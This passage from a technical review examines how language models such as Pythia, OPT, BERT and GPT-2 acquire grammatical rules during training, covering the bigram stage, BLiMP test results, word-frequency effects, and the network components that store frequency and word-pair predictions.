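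The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that has learned which words follow "bike" should already give "admire" a low probability at the first token, whatever it does with "ires". Word frequency could also explain the delay. The singular forms that take two tokens may be rarer, since tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rarer ones, and Wei and colleagues found that BERT needed around 100 examples of a verb form to use it reliably. Comparing verbs with equal frequencies but different numbers of tokens would separate the two explanations.

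The scoring method also affects the results. Some researchers divide a word's log-probability by its number of tokens, so that longer words are not at a disadvantage. For example, if "adm" has a log-probability of −10, "ires" −1 and "admire" −9, the sum for "admires" is −11 and the plural scores higher, but the average is −5.5 and the singular scores higher. The average rises because "ires" is easy to predict after "adm". When Michaelov and Arnett scored the verbs this way, the singular scored higher after every subject once the early stages were over, so they used the sums for their main results.

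### A drop and a recovery in Chinese

Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects in number, but models' accuracy on other rules of Chinese grammar shows a similar dip. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ZhoBLiMP*, wrote templates for 118 kinds of Chinese minimal pair and trained Pythia-type models in five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on three billion tokens of Chinese books. They tested 705 checkpoints. For several phenomena, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling slightly around the first 100 million tokens and then rising.

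To find the cause, Liu and colleagues examined one kind of sentence pair in a 410-million-parameter model. Translated into English, "That man will do what?" is acceptable and "Any man will do what?" is not, because the Chinese word for "any" needs a suitable context, such as a negation, which this question does not provide. They measured the model's preference separately for the opening phrase ("that man" or "any man") and for the rest of the sentence.

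During the first million tokens of training, the model began to give "any man" a higher probability than "that man". It gave the rest of the sentence about the same probability after either phrase, so its accuracy dropped. Between 10 million and 100 million tokens, "that man" became the more probable phrase. Around 100 million tokens, the model also began to give the rest of the sentence a higher probability after "that man" than after "any man", and accuracy rose.

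Only this last change is clear evidence of the grammatical rule. Both opening phrases are acceptable by themselves, and only the words that follow make "any man" wrong. A preference for one phrase can therefore come entirely from word statistics, as with "most students" and "no students" in the English tests. Much of the fall and part of the recovery may have had little to do with grammar.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn patterns within phrases first and relations across the whole sentence later. They call this speculation, and their detailed evidence comes from only one of 118 kinds of pair. The published curves also average over 15 models of very different sizes, and the formula they fitted to the curves includes a term for a temporary dip.

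The timing does not match that of English agreement in any simple way. The Chinese models had received about 6,000 updates by 100 million tokens, because each update used only 16,384 tokens. The Pythia models needed more text but far fewer updates to reach their nearest-noun stage.

### Word pairs or the nearest noun

Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the middle stage is strictly bigram-like or reflects a more general ability to use a short context that gradually grows. A strict bigram model would rely on how often each verb form had followed the specific noun before it. But "bike knows" must be very rare in any text, so after "The athletes near the bike", a model with no useful count for this pair would fall back on the more frequent form, "know", which is correct. Yet accuracy on this kind of sentence fell. The models had probably learned that verbs like "knows" follow singular nouns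 in general, and applied this to whichever noun came last.

A model can generalize in this way and still use only the previous word. If it represents "bike" much like other singular nouns, what it has learned about "the teacher knows" will also affect its prediction after "bike". So the evidence against strict word-pair counts doesn't show that the model was identifying the subject.

Having seen the exact word pair in training does seem to help at first. For *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on about 200 million tokens of web text and divided BLiMP sentences by whether the key phrase appeared word for word in that text. In the pair "The students perform" and "The student perform", for example, the key phrases are "students perform" and "student perform". On the two agreement tests, models with 60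 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on sentences with familiar phrases 300 to 900 steps before they reached it on the rest. Random divisions of the same size did not produce this lag.

This suggests that the models learned from particular word combinations before they generalized. But Muckatira and colleagues did not control for word frequency, and phrases that occur in the training text are likely to contain more frequent words than phrases that don't. In the retraining experiment with BERT, familiar noun-verb pairs had almost no advantage once verb frequency was held constant. The subject also comes directly before the verb in these sentences, so we can't infer from the lag which noun a model makes the verb agree with when there are two.

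Another possibility is that early models make little use of word order. According to *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), models early in training resemble a bag-of-words model, which uses the recent words but ignores their order. They then become more like n-gram models, and later more sensitive to structure. Given "The key to the cabinets", a bag-of-words model has one singular and one plural noun but no information about which is nearer, so nothing obvious would make it switch from "is" to "are". The sharp fall in accuracy on these sentences therefore suggests that by steps 128 to 512 the Pythia models were giving more weight to the nearer noun.

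Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory and say that firm conclusions need further tests of specific predictions. They tested only English subject-verb agreement, with attractors only in prepositional phrases. They used only Pythia models because they knew of no other family with several sizes, repeated training runs and enough early checkpoints.

A useful test would put another word between the attractor and the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". A model that used only the previous word could not use the number of "doctors", while a model that followed the most recent noun would still choose a plural verb. Yao and colleagues wrote sentences of this kind, but used them to study a fully trained model, not the early checkpoints.

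## A small model that keeps its early errors

In most sentences, the Pythia models eventually stopped matching the verb to the nearest noun. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, describe errors that last longer. They tested a small transformer on all 67 sets of BLiMP sentence pairs over the course of one training run. Early in training the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences in 33 of the sets, and it still did in 23 of those at the end. The researchers suspect that misleading word pairs teach the model the wrong preference early and that later training corrects it only weakly.

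### One training run and 67 sets of pairs

The model uses the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, Meta's family of left-to-right transformers. Manna and colleagues trained it on 100 million words from BabyLM, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. They saved checkpoints between steps 100 and 30,800, more often near the start. At up to 32,768 tokens per step, the run covered about a billion tokens, or several passes through the text.

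They score each sentence by its perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens. For each set of 1,000 pairs, they compute a gap:

gap = log(sum of PPL over the grammatical sentences) − log(sum of PPL over the ungrammatical ones)

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two average perplexities. It is negative when the model assigns higher probability to the grammatical sentences on average, and positive when it assigns higher probability to the ungrammatical ones.

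The gap doesn't always agree with accuracy, because a few very improbable sentences can dominate the sums. Suppose the grammatical sentence has a perplexity of 100 and the ungrammatical one 200 in each of nine pairs, and the perplexities in a tenth pair are 10,000 and 5,000. The model is right on nine of the ten pairs, but the sums are 10,900 and 6,800, so the gap is positive and the set counts as wrong.

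Manna and colleagues averaged the gap over the first 30% of checkpoints and over the last 30%. They also estimated a change point for each set, the checkpoint where the average gap before it differs most from the average gap after it.

| Early in training | Late in training | Number of sets | Average change point (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 | 7,351 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 | 5,542 |
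| Wrong | Right | 9 | 20,367 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | |

One of the 24 sets in the second row had corrected itself by the last few checkpoints.

Manna and colleagues infer a critical phase around steps 5,000 to 7,000, in which the model settles many grammatical preferences, right and wrong. The averages are misleading about the timing, because only two of the 67 individual change points fall in that range. Most of those in the first two rows come before step 3,100, and a smaller group comes at step 20,000 or later. A second detection method placed the change point at step 4,900 or 6,850 for 44 of the 67 sets, which fits the claim better. Manna and colleagues preferred the first method because the second found hardly any difference between the groups.

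### The Bigram Hypothesis

The proposed explanation starts from the bigram stage, for which Michaelov and colleagues found evidence in several types of model. During this stage, the prediction depends approximately on the previous word alone:

p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ≈ p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁)

According to the Bigram Hypothesis, if word pairs strongly favour the ungrammatical sentences of a set at this stage, the model keeps the wrong preference. Manna and colleagues accept that a network also learns word categories early and uses them when it lacks data on a particular pair.

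Their main example is a pair from a set that tests two kinds of predicate:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to.
- Patrick is about to talk to.

The first sentence is grammatical because "Patrick" supplies the missing object of the last "to". The second is ungrammatical because "about" doesn't allow this, so the last "to" has no object. The error appears only at the end of the sentence.

The word pairs instead favor the ungrammatical sentence, and they come earlier. In the Corpus of Contemporary American English, "is irritating" occurs once for every 649 occurrences of "is about". "To" is about three times as likely after "irritating" as after "about", which offsets only a little of the difference. Manna and colleagues calculate a bigram perplexity of 1,351.2 for the grammatical sentence and 96.1 for the ungrammatical one.

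These figures fit a calculation over only the two word pairs that differ, "is irritating" and "irritating to" against "is about" and "about to". The remaining pairs are identical and cancel out. The first perplexity is about 14 times the second. Over two pairs, that is a probability ratio of 14.06², or about 198, which is roughly 649 divided by 3.3. If the average covered the whole sentence, including its start and the final period, the grammatical version's perplexity would still be higher, but only about twice the ungrammatical version's.

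To give the grammatical sentence the higher probability, a model has to offset the factor of 198 at the final period. A model that has learned the rule might give the period a probability of 0.4 after "irritating to talk to" and 0.002 after "about to talk to", a ratio of 200, which would be just enough. A bigram model gives the period the same probability in both sentences, because it uses only the previous word, which is "to" in each.

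The same arithmetic shows a problem with the measure. "About" is much more common than "irritating" after "is", and a model with perfect grammar should expect it to be. A model that made the period 50 times less likely after "about to talk to" would have learned a good deal about the construction but would still fail the pair. Comparing only the probability of the period would be a cleaner test. *BLiMP* includes a similar method that compares the probability of one shared word after two different beginnings. On average, this method's results were close to those of whole-sentence scoring, but they differed for some sets.

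### Forty-two matches out of 44

In the March 2026 version of the paper, Manna and colleagues went through the 58 sets in the two "early and throughout" groups by hand and judged which sentences the word pairs would favour, with some frequency checks. They had not yet built a bigram model.

| Judgement | Wrong throughout | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs predict the model's preference | 12 | 30 |
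| Word pairs predict the opposite | 2 | 0 |
| Sentences poorly controlled | 5 | 0 |
| Gap too small or not sustained | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 34 |

Some of the matches are convincing. "Had Bruce ever" can begin a grammatical question and the statement "Bruce had ever" is wrong, but "had ever" is a much more common word pair than "Bruce ever". *BLiMP* reports that the 5-gram model was right on 1% of the sentence pairs in this set and an LSTM on 2%.

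One of the two misses involves pronouns. "Carlos said that Lori helped him" is grammatical, but "Carlos said that Lori helped himself" is not. OPT preferred "himself", even though "him" is far more frequent and the 5-gram model was right on 95% of these pairs. Bigrams therefore cannot be the only source of lasting errors.

The tally is weak evidence because Manna and colleagues already knew which sentences the model preferred when they judged the word pairs. Most sentences contain several pairs that differ, and someone who knows which sentence the model preferred can easily pick the pair that explains the preference. Manna and colleagues mark their prediction for one wrong set with question marks and base it on three-word sequences. To replace these judgements, they planned to train a bigram model on the same 100 million words and require it to predict the direction of every set they had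 not ruled out.

### Agreement and the relative-clause distractor

BLiMP has six sets on subject-verb agreement. In the two hardest, another noun comes between the subject and the verb. The last column gives the accuracy of the 5-gram model from *BLiMP*.

| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical variant | OPT | 5-gram model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dress crumples. | dresses | Right throughout | 81 |
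| The woman cleans every public park. | women | Right throughout | 88 |
| Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald. | haven't | Right only late | 76 |
| This goose isn't bothering Edward. | weren't | Wrong early, then right | 73 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't appear. | don't | Right throughout, by a small margin | 24 |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer. | suffers | Wrong throughout | 22 |

The last row is the clearest agreement case for the hypothesis. "Natalie suffers" is grammatical by itself, but the true subject, "boys", is four words further back. OPT preferred the wrong verb from the early checkpoints to the final ones. That exact pair must be very rare, so the model probably relied on the general pattern of a singular name followed by a singular verb, as the Pythia models seem to have done with "bike knows".

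"A sketch of lights" should be just as misleading, because "lights don't" is a much better word pair than "lights doesn't". The 5-gram model failed on it nearly as often, but OPT leaned slightly towards the right answer. Manna and colleagues left this set out of the tally because the gap was so small, so the tally omits a result unfavourable to the hypothesis.

The two sets in the middle of the table also fit the bigram explanation poorly. "Jeffrey hasn't" is a better word pair than "Jeffrey haven't", and the subject comes directly before the verb, so a bigram model should get these sentences right, but OPT got both sets wrong early in training. Neither counts as a miss, because Manna and colleagues did not assess the nine sets that OPT got right only late in training. They note only that OPT later corrects its error on the goose set.

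A comparison they don't draw supports the idea better. BLiMP has eight sets on agreement between a determiner and its noun. In four of them the two words are adjacent, as in "that chair" against "that chairs", and OPT was right on all four throughout training. In the other four an adjective comes between them, as in "those lucky guys", so no adjacent pair links "those" to "guys". OPT was right on three of these only late in training. The adjective also lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average. The sets test the same rule and differ mainly in the distance between the two words, so this contrast requires no judgement about which word pairs matter.

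### Arbitrary word choice in the test sentences

The hypothesis concerns pairs in which word statistics conflict with grammar. In some BLiMP sets, however, the conflict comes from the words that the test's designers happened to choose. For example, one set tests whether a verb needs an object:

- Robert has saluted.
- Robert has gone to.

Manna and colleagues calculate a bigram perplexity of 5,112.0 for the grammatical sentence and 83.8 for the ungrammatical one, over the part that differs. "Go" is a common verb, and "to" very often follows it. The grammatical sentences in this set mostly use rare single-word verbs such as "yawn" and "vaporize", while many of the ungrammatical ones pair a verb with a preposition, as in "boast about" and "drive to", and these prepositions are among the most frequent words in English.

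*BLiMP* counts such a combination as one vocabulary item and states that differences in word count are generally random across the two halves of a set, though the "Robert" set seems to be an exception. *BLiMP* also argues that odd sentences do no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. That is true when the two share a verb, as in most agreement pairs, but not when their verbs differ. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* criticizes the benchmark's templates for low structural variety and implausible meanings.

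Manna and colleagues excluded the "Robert" set from their tally but kept the "Patrick" set, because they argue that its frequency difference is part of the language. Predicates such as "about" can describe almost any event, whereas those such as "irritating" require someone who can have the experience, so they fit fewer situations and are rarer. A learner of English has to cope with that imbalance, but not with the one that the designers introduced by choosing "saluted" for the "Robert" set.

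The distinction is reasonable for deciding which errors deserve attention, but it is irrelevant to whether bigrams caused them. A bigram model would make both errors, so excluding the "Robert" set removed a match. The distinction was also applied unevenly. All five exclusions for poor control are in the wrong-throughout group, yet one of the 30 matches in the other group compares "have toured that art gallery" with "have coped that art gallery", which also uses different verbs.

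Word frequency can push a model's score on a whole test below chance in the same way. A small French model in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) scored 34% on sentence pairs translated from English. In one set, the grammatical sentence consistently contained a rarer noun, such as "médecin" (doctor) where the ungrammatical one had "chaise" (chair), and the model preferred the more common word regardless of grammar.

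### Reading a 5-gram score on BLiMP

The 5-gram model in *BLiMP* scored 61.2% overall and 60.3% on subject-verb agreement, while people working individually scored 88.6% overall. *BLiMP* concludes that local word statistics alone probably cannot solve the benchmark, which is a reasonable inference from the average score.

The average is a much weaker guide to individual sets. The 5-gram model scored 100% on the set that contrasts "Tara thinks that she sounded like Wayne" with "Tara thinks that herself sounded like Wayne", because "that she" is common and "that herself" is not. A neural network could pass for the same reason, as with "ever" after a relative clause. A high n-gram score doesn't always mean the test is flawed, though. Agreement between "that" and "chair" is a rule about neighbouring words, so counting them is a legitimate way to learn much of it.

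Several BLiMP sets come in pairs with the correct answers reversed, and these show where part of the 61.2% comes from. In one set, the grammatical sentence contains "that" and the ungrammatical one contains "who" or "what". In its counterpart, the words are swapped. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in each set.

| Contrast | Grammatical version of the common wording | 5-gram | LSTM | Grammatical version of the rarer wording | 5-gram | LSTM |
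|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "that" or "who/what", short sentences | "that" is correct | 83 | 97 | "who/what" is correct | 18 | 43 |
| "that" or "who/what", longer sentences | "that" is correct | 81 | 97 | "who/what" is correct | 20 | 14 |
| "about" type or "irritating" type | "about" type is correct | 77 | 93 | "irritating" type is correct | 33 | 34 |

OPT was right throughout on the three sets in the first half of the table and wrong throughout on the three in the second half. A fixed preference for the more common wording would produce both results. On each contrast with "that", the 5-gram model's two scores average 50.5%, which is what a model that didn't know the rule would get by always choosing the same word. The 5-gram model's overall benchmark score therefore depends partly on how many sets have word statistics that favour the grammatical sentence.

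This also makes the 42 matches weaker evidence for the hypothesis. A preference for "that" after a verb accounts for four of them, two right and two wrong, so they are not four separate successes. The model's high score on "that" sentences also does not mean that it had learned one half of the rule but not the other.

### Stuck or undertrained

OPT's overall accuracy was lower than that of every model in the original BLiMP comparison, including the 5-gram model. Manna and colleagues expected this because their model had less text and less training. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) lists scores from 75% to 86% for other models trained on 100 million words, and 59% for a BERT-type model trained on only one million. So the amount of text alone can't explain OPT's low score.

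The training schedule may be part of the reason. Training usually starts with a low learning rate, which rises over a warm-up period. Here the warm-up was set to 32,000 steps, but the run ended at step 30,800, so the learning rate never reached its planned maximum. If it rose linearly, as is usual, it was at about a fifth of that maximum at step 6,000. Manna and colleagues found that the attention layers' weights began to differ from one another at around steps 4,000 to 6,000, which they connect with the change points. A different warm-up could have changed the timing of both.

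Dividing surprisal by the number of tokens may also affect individual results, as it did for "admires" in the Pythia experiments. OPT's vocabulary has only 16,384 tokens, so its tokenizer splits many words into pieces. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) restricts its BLiMP tests to pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens, because unequal lengths distort the comparison.

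Some of the errors don't depend on this particular run. The LSTM and Transformer-XL in *BLiMP*, each trained on roughly 100 million tokens, were also right on only 14% and 17% of the longer sentences that require "who" or "what". GPT-2, trained on about 80 times as much text, was right on 56%. Manna and colleagues used only one set of starting weights, but a second run would probably show a similar pattern. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* reports that models learn the BLiMP phenomena in a consistent order across starting weights and architectures.

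The model's early preference may have caused its later error, or both may reflect the same word statistics, which influence every whole-sentence score at every checkpoint. Researchers could test this by training the model first on text with fewer of the misleading word pairs, then on ordinary text. If the early preference is the cause, the model should still do better at the end. Manna and colleagues hope eventually to steer training at this stage, but they have not yet tried it.

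*Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024), an earlier study with a different aim, followed ten models from two architectural families and classified the shapes of their learning curves. Some curves rose steeply and levelled off, some were S-shaped or U-shaped, and others fitted no simple description. In both this study and that of Manna and colleagues, models had lasting difficulty with words such as "ever", reflexive pronouns and restrictions on forming questions. Manna and colleagues suggest that some of the irregular curves may come from models recovering from early errors.

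Their groups can't be used to test this suggestion, because the classification ignores the middle 40% of checkpoints. If the model started out right on a set, went wrong during those checkpoints and then recovered, the set would still count as right throughout.

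## Where frequency and word-pair predictions are stored in the network

The small model that Manna and colleagues trained still favoured many common words and word pairs at the end of training. Larger models make fewer such errors, but they may still contain the preferences that cause them. By removing or isolating parts of trained transformers, researchers have found components that raise the probability of frequent words and others that predict the next word from the current one.

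### From internal state to word probabilities

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and then a feed-forward layer, which processes each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the position's internal state, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers.

After the last layer, the prediction head turns this state into probabilities. In GPT-2, it rescales the state to a standard size, which gives a vector h, and adds a vector b that is the same for every input. Each word w in the vocabulary has its own output vector v(w). The word's score is the inner product of the two (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results):

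score(w) = (h + b) · v(w) = h · v(w) + b · v(w)

The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum over all words. The difference between two words' scores is therefore their log-odds:

ln [P(is) / P(are)] = h · (v(is) − v(are)) + b · (v(is) − v(are))

Only h depends on the sentence. The second term is the same after "The keys" as after "The key", so it can serve as the frequency term, as ln 2 does in the cabinet example.

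One vector can raise the scores of all frequent words at once if their output vectors point partly in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vectors measure 3 for "the", 2 for "is", 1.3 for "are" and −1 for "stimulates" along that direction. Adding a vector of length 1 in that direction changes the four scores by these amounts. "Is" gains 0.7 on "are", which roughly doubles its odds against "are" whether the subject is singular or plural.

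### Removing the added vector from GPT-2 and BERT

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, tested whether b works this way. They ran 5,000 web texts through two sizes of BERT and four sizes of GPT-2 and averaged each model's predictions over all positions. Then they measured, with and without b, how far this average diverged from the word frequencies in the training text. The table also gives GPT-2's perplexity on human-written text.

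| GPT-2 version | Divergence with b | Divergence without b | Perplexity with b | Perplexity without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without b, GPT-2 small gave common words too little probability and rare words too much. Its average surprisal rose by 1.22 nats per token, compared with 0.06 for GPT-2 XL. A close match between a model's average predictions and word frequencies is not by itself a sign of a shortcut, because a perfect model would match them too. The experiment shows that GPT-2 small needs b to match word frequencies on average, but not that b is too strong in any particular sentence.

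In GPT-2 XL, b still points towards frequent words. The rank correlation between b · v(w) and word frequency is 0.70, not far below the 0.78 in GPT-2 small. But the vector contributes little, so the largest model must balance common and rare words mostly through other components. Kobayashi and colleagues do not explain which ones, or why size makes a difference.

BERT has a second bias with a separate number for every word, which could store word frequencies. Removing it from the smaller BERT raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, whereas removing b raised it to 0.39. The state just before b is added was also nearly perpendicular to b, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Kobayashi and colleagues infer that the frequency preference enters only in the prediction head. The cosine is slightly weaker evidence for this than it seems, since two random directions in 768 dimensions would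 average about 0.03.

The vector b also changes with the training text. After further training of GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation of b · v(w) with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original text fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

The vector b may be the output-layer preference that could explain why Wei and colleagues' BERT model chose "combat" over "combats". Kobayashi and colleagues weakened b and measured the quality of text that GPT-2 generated, but they did not test verb forms. Halving the vector in GPT-2 large made the text more varied and raised perplexity only from 12.7 to 12.9. Weakening it too far produced repetition and ungrammatical passages, especially in the small models. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because weakening b also lowers the probability of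 punctuation marks, which are very frequent tokens.

### A frequency bias set before training

Since networks spend their first few hundred steps learning word frequencies, one could supply the frequencies at the start. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, did this with the bias that has a separate number for every word. Its effect is to multiply two terms:

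P(w | context) ∝ exp(score of w from the context) × exp(bias of w)

If the bias of w is ln P(w), a network that has learned nothing about context already predicts the word frequencies.

They tested the method on six translation tasks. On five, the translations were as good as or better than those of models whose bias started at zero or that had no bias. Translation quality also improved sooner in training on five of the six. In the models that started at zero, the bias hardly changed during training, so these networks must have stored word frequencies elsewhere. This agrees with the small role of the same bias in BERT.

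Models usually give higher probability to correct words that are frequent than to those that are rare. When Meister and colleagues removed the preset bias from a trained model, this trend reversed. Word frequency was apparently stored in the bias rather than in the rest of the network, so developers can create this separation by presetting the bias.

Meister and colleagues also suspected that the early frequency stage might cause BERT's later preference for the more common verb form. To test this, they penalized models for matching word frequencies during the first steps of training, then returned to normal training. The final translations were no better, and some were worse. This result is discouraging for the idea of steering models past their early preferences, but the experiment measured translation quality, not the choice between verb forms.

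### Neurons that shift predictions towards word frequency

A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number, its activation, from the internal state. It then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the state. Its influence therefore varies with the context, whereas b is constant.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M that act through word frequency. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this while holding constant the part of the model's output scores that varies with log word frequency. If the loss changes much less the second time, the neuron works mainly by raising or lowering words' scores according to their frequency. They found a small group of such neurons, and similar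 ones in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions came to the word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues showed that higher activation of one neuron moves the predictions toward those frequencies and makes the model less confident. Surprisingly, the neuron does this by making common words less likely and rare words more likely. They infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants.

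This matters for agreement because moving a whole distribution towards word frequency does not necessarily favour the more frequent of two verb forms. To the extent that this neuron acts through frequency, a higher activation would lower "is" relative to "are". Stolfo and colleagues did not test grammatical contrasts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

They also note that the normalization step in Meta's LLaMA models has no added vector like b. Any frequency preference in those models must come from other components, so Kobayashi and colleagues' finding does not directly apply to them.

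### A bigram model inside a larger one

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, asked whether a trained transformer contains a small set of weights that predicts the next word from the current word alone. They left the weights of Pythia and GPT-2 models unchanged and trained a mask, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each weight. A weight with the value 0 is switched off. During the search, the values move towards 0 or 1, until the mask amounts to a list of weights to keep. The search minimizes

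loss = cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model) + λ × average mask value

The first term is the masked model's average surprisal on words drawn from the bigram probabilities, so it is lowest when the model's predictions match those probabilities. The second term penalizes each weight that the mask keeps, and a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork. The mask does not cover the word vectors or the normalization step, so those stay in place.

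In all the models, from 70 million to a billion parameters, the best subnetworks' surprisals correlated with true bigram surprisals at 0.96 or more. The correlation stopped rising once subnetworks had about 10 million weights, regardless of the model's size. The table shows that much smaller subnetworks came close to this correlation.

| Model | Weights kept | Share of weights (%) | Correlation with bigrams: subnetwork | Correlation with bigrams: full model |
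|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 7.2 million | 8.5 | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| Pythia-1B | 1.4 million | 0.17 | 0.959 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1 | 0.952 | 0.624 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10 | 0.946 | 0.583 |

The first feed-forward layer had more of the kept weights than any other part of the network. In the final Pythia-1B model, 82.1% of the kept weights were in feed-forward layers and 17.9% were in attention, which is consistent with predicting the next word from the current word alone.

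The subnetwork persists after the whole model stops behaving like a bigram model. In Pythia-1B, it reproduced bigram predictions best at around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model was most bigram-like. It then became less compact. With half a million weights, its estimated correlation with bigram predictions fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training, perhaps because the model had begun to use some of the same weights for subtler predictions.

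A high correlation alone is weak evidence that training put a bigram model in the network, because the search can find one even in a largely random network. With no penalty on size, the search reached a correlation of 0.986 in a version of Pythia-1B whose weights were random except for the trained word vectors, compared with 0.987 in the trained model. The correlation fell when the word vectors were random too, though it still reached 0.896, so much of the bigram information must be in the word vectors. The kept weights were also concentrated in the first feed-forward layer before any training, so their location may partly reflect how the search works.

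Removing the bigram subnetwork gives better evidence that it matters. When Chang and Bergen removed it from Pythia-1B, where it makes up 0.17% of the weights, the model's loss rose sharply and its text became repetitions of one frequent token. Removing a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, made almost no difference. They also searched for the small set of weights that best reproduced the full model's predictions. This set contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance.

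The damage shows that the model needs these weights, but not that it needs them for bigram predictions. The first layer of a transformer has to turn information about the current word into information about the next one. In GPT-2 large, the first layer's output was already closer to the final state than to the original word vectors, and the subnetworks reproduced this change. Removing them may do damage because it breaks a step that every later layer depends on. Trained transformers also contain redundant paths, and Chang and Bergen accept that other weights could produce bigram predictions.

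### Neurons for particular words

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found word-specific predictions spread over many more layers. They ran Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than five million tokens of text and recorded which feed-forward neurons were active. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it activated at least 95% of the time those tokens appeared.

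The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, all in the first half of the network, and together they covered over 10,000 tokens. Each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below it had missed. Other neurons detected pairs and triples of tokens, and the larger models had more of these too.

The vector that a detector adds tends to raise the scores of likely next words. For example, one neuron that responds to "weather" raises "patterns" and "conditions". This suggests that a model could store word pairs this way, with a detector for "cabinet" that raises "is". More than 80% of the detectors also lower the score of the word that activates them.

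However, the example detector neurons that Voita and colleagues published would be poor at conveying whether a noun is singular or plural. One responds to both "title" and "titles", and another to both "school" and "schools". Such a neuron adds the same vector for both forms, so it can favour "is" after one and "are" after the other only through the strength of its activation. The paper did not examine verbs, and a model may also have detectors that separate singular from plural nouns.

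### Do later layers correct an early guess?

If early layers supply local predictions, attention and later layers must override them when the context calls for a different word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) shows a local prediction competing with one based on context. After "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Keeping only the largest components of feed-forward weights lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300.

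They also trained a small two-layer transformer on artificial sequences. A trigger symbol was followed half the time by a symbol that varied between sequences, and half by a fixed noise symbol. The model learned to predict the noise first. Its attention then learned to find the varying symbol earlier in the sequence. When they removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the varying symbol a probability of about 0.98. In this model, the fixed word-pair prediction and the contextual one were in different parts of the network.

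"Madrid is located in the" is a grammatical beginning, so raising "Spain" did not correct a grammatical error. The result therefore does not show that, after "The keys to the cabinet", "is" comes from the feed-forward layers and "are" arrives through attention.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole network as guessing first and refining later. The study used a tuned lens, a trained linear transformation that converts an intermediate state into word probabilities. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses, compared with about a third at the last layer. About 80% of the early guesses from this group had changed by the last layer.

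The lens may create some of these guesses itself. Chang and Bergen found that a linear transformation of the word vectors alone, with no transformer layers, could reach a correlation of 0.936 with bigram surprisals in Pythia-1B. They therefore do not claim that full models make a bigram prediction in an early layer and then revise it. Gupta and colleagues report checks on the lens that support their interpretation, but their experiments swapping internal states between inputs concern multiple-choice questions, not word frequency.

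### Studies that measured grammatical errors

Together, these experiments suggest that fully trained models contain separable components that favour frequent words or familiar word pairs, and that the rest of the network has to outweigh these components when they favour the wrong word. None of the experiments measured agreement errors. Three other studies tested grammar, but none traced errors to these components.

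*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) ranks BLiMP sentence pairs by how much more frequent the differing words are in the grammatical sentence than in the ungrammatical one. It defines frequency bias as a model's accuracy on the top third of pairs minus its accuracy on the bottom third. The bias was as high as 13.7 points in standard models trained on about 10 million words.

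To reduce the bias, the researchers changed the training target. They split the reward between the word that came next and words with a similar mix of parts of speech, so that rare words would learn from common ones. When half the reward went to the similar words, the bias of a small BERT-type model fell from 9.8 points to −0.2, but its overall BLiMP score rose only from 71.4% to 72.1%. If accuracy on the middle third stayed the same, the model gained about 6 points where frequency had misled it and lost about 4 where frequency had helped.

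These scores combine all 67 BLiMP sets, so they don't show the effect on agreement. The method may work poorly for agreement because its 12 parts of speech include only one for verbs. "Add" and "adds" therefore count as similar, and the training target can reward the wrong form along with the right one.

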